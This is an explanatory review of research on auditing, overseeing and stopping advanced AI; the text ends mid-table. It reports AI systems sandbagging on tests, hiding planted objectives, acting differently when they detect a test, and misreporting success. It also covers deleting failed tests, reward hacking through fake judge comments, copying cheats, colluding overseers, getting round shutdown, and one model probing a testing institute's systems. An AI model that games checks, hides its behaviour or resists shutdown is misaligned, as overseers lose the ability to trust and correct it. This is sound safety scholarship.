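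Zhong and colleagues chose Askell for the wider comparison because her effect on Claude was among the largest, so her results aren't typical of well-known researchers. When they repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, she ranked only 45th, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came first. It seems unlikely that any company trained for this effect on purpose, and Zhong and colleagues saw nothing obviously harmful in it. They point out that safety tests usually involve invented people and companies, so the tests could easily miss behaviour that appears only with a real and important person. A superintelligence would probably know who its official examiner was, so such tests could miss how it behaves towards that person.

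Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it. In the main runs on Claude, this reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. Among the 24 models, older ones mentioned it fairly often (30% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5), while the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, even though their behaviour still shifted. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that written reasoning is in general becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

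### Searching for planted flaws

To test how well auditors find hidden problems, researchers train a flaw into a model on purpose and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic and others, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its training scored it, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

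UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a harder game, in which the auditors were less successful. They had to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Sandbagging is a serious problem because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, and the other three were honest. A second team of the same size had to work out which were which.

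In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and look at the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were confident only Cedar, which was one of the two sandbaggers, was fit for release.

Cedar fooled them because the other team had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, so it reproduced that model's genuine mistakes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that also included a couch and four chairs, Cedar gave a plausible wrong answer, 8. With the password, it gave the correct answer, 11. The honest models had harmless quirks that looked suspicious. One kept using double negatives, and another switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasoned.

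In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained Cedar on one correctly answered test question, and its scores jumped across several tests, so they identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they lost confidence in their earlier, correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagger, and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. They had run out of time to train Oak on the one kind of task where it was holding back. Later analysis showed that this training would have exposed the sandbagging.

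With the deeper access, training on a single example brought both sandbaggers up to full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was less useful for identifying sandbaggers than for restoring their hidden abilities. The restored score may be enough for a developer that only wants to know what its model can do, but an inquiry into whether the model was dishonest would need more evidence.

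Taylor and colleagues do not turn these results into a detection rate. The results come from one team of auditors and ten models, counting an easier practice round. Scores from human games are always a little unreliable because the samples are so small, and auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer.

AuditBench gets round this by using an AI system as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to teach the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model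 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced into the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
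| Summaries from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjustment of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best results depended on the helper model, which produced many varied inputs at once and returned all the tested model's responses. When the agent was given the same techniques without the helper, it did no better than with plain chat, partly because it often didn't use them.

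One of the planted behaviours was to give only praise to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's part of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked there, because its training conversations had included many such users. The agent then tried claiming different employers and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

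Tricks like these may not work for long. Forcing opening words into an answer works because the model continues as though it had written them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) investigate whether models can detect when someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages. They warn that many safety studies could lose their validity if models can act on this.

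### Reading a model's internal activity

Apart from the adjustment towards honesty and the tools that read internal activity, the methods so far deal only with a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens in between. When a network processes a word, each of its units produces a number, called an activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Patterns in the activations often correspond to something a person can name, such as "this text is fictional" or "this is about government regulation".

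Researchers have several ways to find these patterns. A probe is a simple formula that they fit to activations from known examples, such as honest and deceptive statements, and then apply to new activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into thousands of features, most of which people can roughly label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English.

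An auditor can use these tools to find leads. One AuditBench behaviour was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of the model with this bias, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features connected with AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. With an activation oracle, it found the bias in 14. But it found the bias in 15 with two of the helper-model techniques, which don't involve looking inside the model.

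Interpretability also lets researchers change what a model seems to believe and watch what follows, which they can't do through conversation. Researchers at Anthropic found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them while the model was working. Hobbhahn explains that the model then mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later system card in which Anthropic suppressed one internal sign of test awareness and misaligned behaviour increased moderately, while suppressing random patterns had much less effect.

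This is probably interpretability's most valuable contribution to auditing so far, because it bears directly on the problem of the 30 informative trials. If auditors could switch off a model's recognition of tests, all 3,000 trials would be informative. They can't yet do this reliably. Suppressing the pattern researchers have found may leave others in place, and it may disturb the model in ways unrelated to tests.

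The tools also raise false alarms. In the UK AISI game, a deception probe correctly indicated that one of the sandbaggers was hiding something, but the auditors didn't trust it because it had also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and they had no good way to tell which of its signals were real. In AuditBench, models that researchers had pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

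The internal tools gave discouraging results on the AuditBench models that were less likely to confess. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models given the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

An activation oracle has a further weakness if auditors build it from the model they are investigating. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues trained one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), each oracle tended to miss its own model's fixation but could still detect the other model's. Auditors can avoid this by starting from a model they already trust. For a superintelligence, though, a trusted model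 would probably be much weaker and might lack the concepts needed to describe what it was reading.

Probes have a similar limit. To build one for deception, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive. They can collect plenty of ordinary lies, but they would have no examples of deception that only a superintelligence could think of, and such deception might not produce the same pattern of activity inside the model as ordinary lies do.

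### Flaws that nobody planted

Models also develop flaws that researchers did not deliberately introduce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a Transluce study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded checks on their work in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported with a green tick that the tests were converted.

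Ordinary testing can easily find a fault that common. By the 3/n rule, about 150 representative sessions would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. But the faults auditors have found are the ones frequent or visible enough to detect, so UK AISI treats its own counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds. In its most striking case, a model faced a test that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

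Experiments with planted flaws have a known answer, which these discoveries lack. They therefore show how often auditors miss a flaw and how often they report one in a model that has none. If an audit of a real model finds nothing, the auditors can't tell whether they have missed something. They also don't know when to stop looking, whereas the AuditBench agent could assume that every model had a flaw and had ten guesses to identify it.

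The failures in these experiments are more informative than the successes. If skilled people with 160 hours can't identify a simple trick in a model much less capable than they are, nobody should expect the same methods to expose a superintelligence. A success is much weaker evidence that the methods would work on one. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it and can leave clear traces, so Sheshadri and colleagues think planted flaws may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely from ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that hidden abilities are easier to draw out of a password-locked model than out of one that underperforms to achieve some goal.

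Planted flaws may be harder to find in other respects. A model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to plan it in its written reasoning, where auditors could catch it. A model that started sandbagging on its own might leave more evidence. Brazilek and Ornament cite recent results in which models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety, though apparently no one had trained them to.

How often an audit finds a flaw depends heavily on how the flaw got into the model. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the method of planting and hiding flaws that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours and the same underlying model. Nobody knows whether either method resembles the way a flaw would develop in a superintelligence, so neither figure can be used to predict how well audits would work on one.

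Every model flaw in these experiments was also a fixed habit. Cedar couldn't identify the auditors, study their methods or change its behaviour when they came close to finding the flaw. A superintelligence with something to hide could do all of this, and might have read every published paper on auditing. Human auditors would be at a disadvantage even with unlimited access to such a system, and most proposals to offset this involve giving them their own AI systems.

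## Can weaker overseers judge a stronger system?

A superintelligence's overseers would nearly always be judging work they couldn't have done themselves, since anyone who could do that work would have little need for the superintelligence. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to make such judgments possible, usually with help from other AI systems.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 1,400 hours to read it once, and might still not know whether it was safe to run.

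### When checking is easier than doing

Some work is much easier to check than to do, and machine-checked proofs are the extreme case. Other answers come with little evidence that they are right. If an AI system recommends Alaska for a holiday, the traveller can confirm that Alaska has hotels, but she can't tell whether there was a better choice without looking at the alternatives.

Claims that something is absent are especially hard to check. Suppose an AI system reports that a program has a hidden backdoor on line 4,012. The judge can read that line. If the system reports that the program has no backdoor, she would have to understand the whole program to confirm it. She could instead offer a second AI system a reward for finding a backdoor, and she would only have to check whatever it found.

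### Debate on one claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

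A small version of their prime-counting example shows how the method works. Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge only has time to add small numbers and test a single number at the end. The rules make Alice split her claim in half, so she says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the second half again. She then claims one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the last pair, which leaves Alice claiming that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob.

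Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to the false total she is defending, so at least one of them is false at every step. For the numbers up to a trillion, the debate would take about 40 steps, and the judge would still test only one number.

Arguments about software can narrow similarly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on an outside library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up which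 version is installed.

Irving and colleagues also show that, in theory, a debate between perfect players lets a judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took. A manageable amount grows like some fixed power of the problem's length, while an unmanageable one might double with every added symbol. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one example of a PSPACE problem. Without a debate, the judge can solve only problems that take a manageable amount of time, though she can deal with some others if somebody gives her a solution to check.

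*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript, at least in a formal model of debate. That would matter in practice because human attention is limited.

These results assume perfect debaters, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy. In the original version of debate, the honest side might need an exponential number of steps to win, which no real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which the honest side always needs only a manageable number, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But under these rules the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too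 long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew which half was false. But Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when they ran debates between people, many on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They call these obfuscated arguments.

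Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are correct. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody had found its factors when they wrote. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

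Obfuscation would be a serious problem with a superintelligence because experts often can't explain their knowledge in small steps. A doctor may be rightly confident in a diagnosis because she has seen thousands of patients, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. A superintelligence would probably have the same difficulty most of the time.

In prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. Instead, he gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and on average she loses.

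However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. If a conclusion depends on all of 100 independent steps being true, and Bob assigns each a probability of 97%, the chance that they all hold is only about 5%. To rebut him, Alice would have to win an argument over three percentage points. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in these probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. A true claim supported only by unstable arguments would lose. An argument that a program works because it passes many overlapping tests could be stable.

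This is a cautious way to fail, and a safety inspector might well accept it. But the theory is still young. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the paper's authors found and fixed. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a separate worry that a debater could stay honest and follow the rules while using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't.

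### Experiments with real judges

The largest recent experiment with people gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers designed the experiment so that roughly half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

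Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Groups of people whose votes had different weights did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. An examiner who was right 58% of the time would still approve many false accounts.

AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. On panels of similar AI judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed on diverse panels.

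*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. AI judges assessed whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems were correct. A critic helped in three of five pairings of critic and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as though it were testimony. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique may be enough.

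Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that a superintelligence's critic would also have to be very capable. The judge would then need some way to check the critic.

Debate may be more useful during training, where a model has many thousands of chances to learn what its judge will accept. It can learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments that seemed to come from the judge. When training was 30% complete, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its scores kept rising while its answers got worse.

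When the solver faced a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. The solver's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The solver's accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge when it could. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long answers that swayed the judge. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. A superintelligence would presumably find ways around the rules that are harder to notice than long answers.

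### Training a strong model on weak answers

Weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger system to learn the intended task from a weaker judge's flawed labels, rather than trying to improve the judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by having a small model label examples, such as marking sentences as positive or negative, and then training a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes.

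"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones and measured how much of the performance gap between them this closed. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% after training on correct labels, a score of 75% after training on the weak model's labels means the strong model has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training was adjusted to encourage confident predictions.

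The strong model could outperform its teacher because it already had many of the abilities the task required, and the labels mainly had to indicate which ones to use. This is encouraging for oversight because people might be able to get a superintelligence to apply a concept such as honesty even if they cannot recognise every dishonest answer themselves.

But the method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what overseers do. Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may be too easy. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by capable people, so it had already seen answers better than its teacher's. That training also gave it little practice at imitating a small model's mistakes. A superintelligence would be very good at imitating human mistakes, and might learn to predict what its overseers would say instead of what is true. Overseers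 might not be able to tell the difference during training, because nobody would have the correct labels to check its answers against.

### Chains of overseers

If the gap between people and a superintelligence is too wide, people might cross it in stages. They would check a slightly stronger model, use that model to check a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often this would work. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is D points below another's, the expected chance that the weaker player wins is

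1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, this is 1/11, or about 9%. At 200 points it is 24%, and at 800 it is 1%.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers with the best number of steps would successfully oversee a system 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer.

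| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful feature hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures differ from each other, and from the 9% in ordinary Elo, because the 400 points measure general ability, which helps more in some games than in others. In Mafia, extra ability helped players detect lies more than it helped them lie. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. In Wargames, extra ability barely helped the attackers, but the estimate for overseers is very low, presumably because the game favours escape from the start.

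Debate's 51.7% success rate is by far the highest, but a judge would get 50% by guessing at random. Random play almost never wins the other games. Success rates fall further as the gap between the overseer and the stronger system grows.

A chain of overseers helps only if the game favours the overseer. If neither role has an advantage and general ability counts in full, the weaker side wins 9% of the time across a single gap of 400 points. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance of success to about 6%, because both steps must succeed and each has a 24% chance. If the overseer's role is worth an extra 400 points, the single step succeeds 50% of the time, while the two smaller steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Designing games that favour the overseer therefore matters more than adding links to the chain.

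People would also have to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight had a 1% chance of permanent failure, the chance of still having control after 69 rounds would be about 50%.

The percentages are rough estimates. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, and they told models to misbehave rather than studying models that did so unprompted. Their calculation also assumes that the links in the chain are independent, but in a real chain, a misaligned overseer could approve the next model because of that model's flaws.

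### Why use AI to oversee AI?

Part of the case for AI overseers is the number of actions to check. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day, and a person can check one a minute for eight hours a day, checking them all would take about 21,000 people. Incident investigators have started to use AI agents for a similar reason.

AI systems can also improve oversight methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of this gap in seven days. The agents reached 97% after another five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

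These were small models, and when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On maths problems, for instance, one noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it could score well without using the weak model's labels as intended. Still, such cheap work would let overseers try far more methods than they could with people alone.

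### Ten overseers with one blind spot

Cheap overseers can be used in large numbers, but adding more helps only if they miss different flaws. Suppose each of ten overseers misses 20% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same flaw is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But ten copies of one model with the same blind spot would all miss the same 20%, so together they would catch no more flaws than a single copy.

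Real overseers would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each overseer misses 20% of all flaws. Half of those are flaws that no overseer can see, and the other misses are independent. Adding a second overseer then reduces the share of flaws that everyone misses from 20% to about 11%. Eight more reduce it to 10%, and further overseers wouldn't lower it. Even this is optimistic, because a superintelligence that wanted to hide something would look for the flaws that no overseer could see.

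*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that AI models share mistakes. The study measured how often two models gave the same wrong answers, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Across 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even between models from different developers.

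Goel and colleagues also found that all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model, marking answers without a key, judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Weak-to-strong training also worked better when the teacher and student made different mistakes.

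These results come from models from 2025 or earlier answering test questions, so they don't show how similar today's models would be as safety auditors. But they give reason to doubt that a model from another company would be an independent auditor.

### Cheating that spreads, and collusion

Models that behave well alone can also misbehave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated anyway. When they shared a record of their work and saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

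In one experiment, an accurate overseer didn't stop agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated, because the rejected code contained a method that worked on the test. Explicit warnings reduced cheating more. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 with a second. An operator could also keep rejected work out of the shared record, since only 4% of agents cheated when they had seen only honest work there.

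The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The experiments tested agents doing work rather than judging it, but if AI overseers could see one another's past verdicts, one mistaken approval might spread in much the same way.

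Collusion would be more deliberate than what those agents did without agreeing on a plan. An overseer would knowingly cover for the system it was supposed to check. Debate discourages this during training because a debater that lets a lie pass loses reward, but after training there may be no reward to lose. Two copies of one model with the same hidden aim might not even need to communicate to collude, since each could predict what the other would do.

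Operators could plant known flaws and see whether the overseers report them, though the overseers might recognise these as tests. Operators could also use an older, weaker model that is less likely to share the superintelligence's aims. It would miss a lot, but it might still be a far better critic than the human judges, who could then learn from it if they checked its claims.

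## Could people stop it, and who would hold that power?

An overseer who correctly judges that a system is dangerous still needs a way to stop it. In 1951 Alan Turing mentioned an obvious one, "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this remark and examines whether an intelligent machine would let people switch it off.

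### Why a machine might avoid shutdown

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. The same is true of nearly every other goal, so researchers call self-preservation an *instrumentally convergent* goal, meaning that agents with very different aims would all find it useful.

An agent also has a reason to keep its goals as they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare a change of goals to a pill that makes people want to commit murder (reproduced in Raemon, 2025, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*). Most people would refuse the pill, even knowing they would enjoy the murders afterwards, because they object to murder. For the same reason, an agent that cares only about making titanium cubes would resist any change that led it to make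 fewer of them.

These arguments assume an agent that pursues goals over time, which a language model answering a question about tax law may not do. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the usual arguments leave a lot out even for agents that do pursue such goals. An agent may have several goals, and one could be to respect what people want. Staying on would help it fetch coffee, but ignoring a request to stop would conflict with its goal of respecting what people want.

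Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that a shutdown request can change what an agent prefers, just as his dog prefers to eat something disgusting off the pavement until told to drop it. The request is evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind disobeying them.

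Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar make a different argument, about situations an agent never met in training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training. For each set that favours shutdown in the new situation, they can construct many others that favour carrying on, so shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad objects that trained models do generalise. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if albino snakes never appeared in training.

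In tests, some current models have got round a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though clearer instructions usually reduced this.

Thorstad's objections seem right, and they show that resistance to shutdown isn't inevitable. But overseers would most need a working switch when the system's goals were wrong, and then they couldn't count on the system to respect their wishes. Thorstad would answer that a system can be imperfect without being indifferent to catastrophe. He notes that his dog sometimes disobeys but, in his words, "will not eat me". But dogs have been bred for thousands of years to live with people, and nobody has any experience with superintelligences.

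### Corrigibility

Overseers would want a superintelligent AI to be corrigible, a term Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system tends to repair it, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

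Soares and colleagues then tried to specify a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. It should shut down when someone presses the button, and otherwise do its normal work. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

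The hard part is choosing the score for shutting down. Suppose the agent runs a factory and expects to score 100 from normal work. If shutdown scores 0, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutdown scores 200, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. A score of 100 removes both reasons, but only until circumstances change. A flood that cuts the expected score from normal work to 50 would give the agent a reason to seek shutdown, and a large order that raises it to 150 would give the agent a reason to prevent it.

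The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the shutdown score continually so that the two cases always come out equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined, the agent receives a correction for each action *a*:

f(a) = (expected score from normal work if nobody presses the button) − (expected score from shutdown if somebody does)

With this correction, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will never give up anything to make a press more or less likely. But until then it acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, which has two bad effects.

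One problem concerns the systems the agent builds. If it is writing software for cranes on a building site, and a stop function would take one extra minute to write, it will leave the function out, because it chooses as if nobody will ever need it.

The other, stranger effect is that the agent may try to get itself shut down when things go badly. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent's calculation considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place the coin lands heads in all of them. The calculation therefore gives 10, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after every setback so that people would press it.

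Adding penalties for deception doesn't work well either, because the agent would still have a reason to deceive and would look for methods that the penalty's definition didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for a system halfway through putting up a building. Dropping control of the cranes at once might endanger people, but dismantling the site safely could take days, and part of the system would have to keep running.

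Later MIRI workshops, which included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, didn't find a good solution. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think the underlying reason for the failures is that training a system to be more capable means training it to find ways round obstacles, including guardrails.

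However, the proofs are about agents that maximise an explicit utility function, and nobody writes one into a language model. Today's models might therefore be easier to correct than the theory suggests. But developers who train a model to accept correction have no precise description of the behaviour they want, and the model might accept correction only in situations like those in training.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would be accepting constraints it could overcome. It might do so because it valued them, but getting it to value them is the original problem. A design that no amount of intelligence could defeat would also work, but nobody has demonstrated one. The paper leaves open the more hopeful possibility that the system might decide for itself that keeping people's trust was worthwhile.

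### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a machine that aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The machine can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the machine thinks its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. If it acts without asking, the expected value is

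0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0,

the same as switching itself off. A perfect human would allow the plan if it was good and block it if it was bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine has a reason of its own to leave the switch working, because her decision tells it something it didn't know.

If she makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, she allows a good plan with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Deferring is then worth

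0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 15 = 2.4,

which is still better than acting alone. But a machine that is certain its plan is worth +10 would get only 7 on average by deferring to her, since she would block the plan 30% of the time. It gains 3 by ignoring her.

| Machine's choice | Unsure of its plan | Certain of +10 |
|---|---|---|
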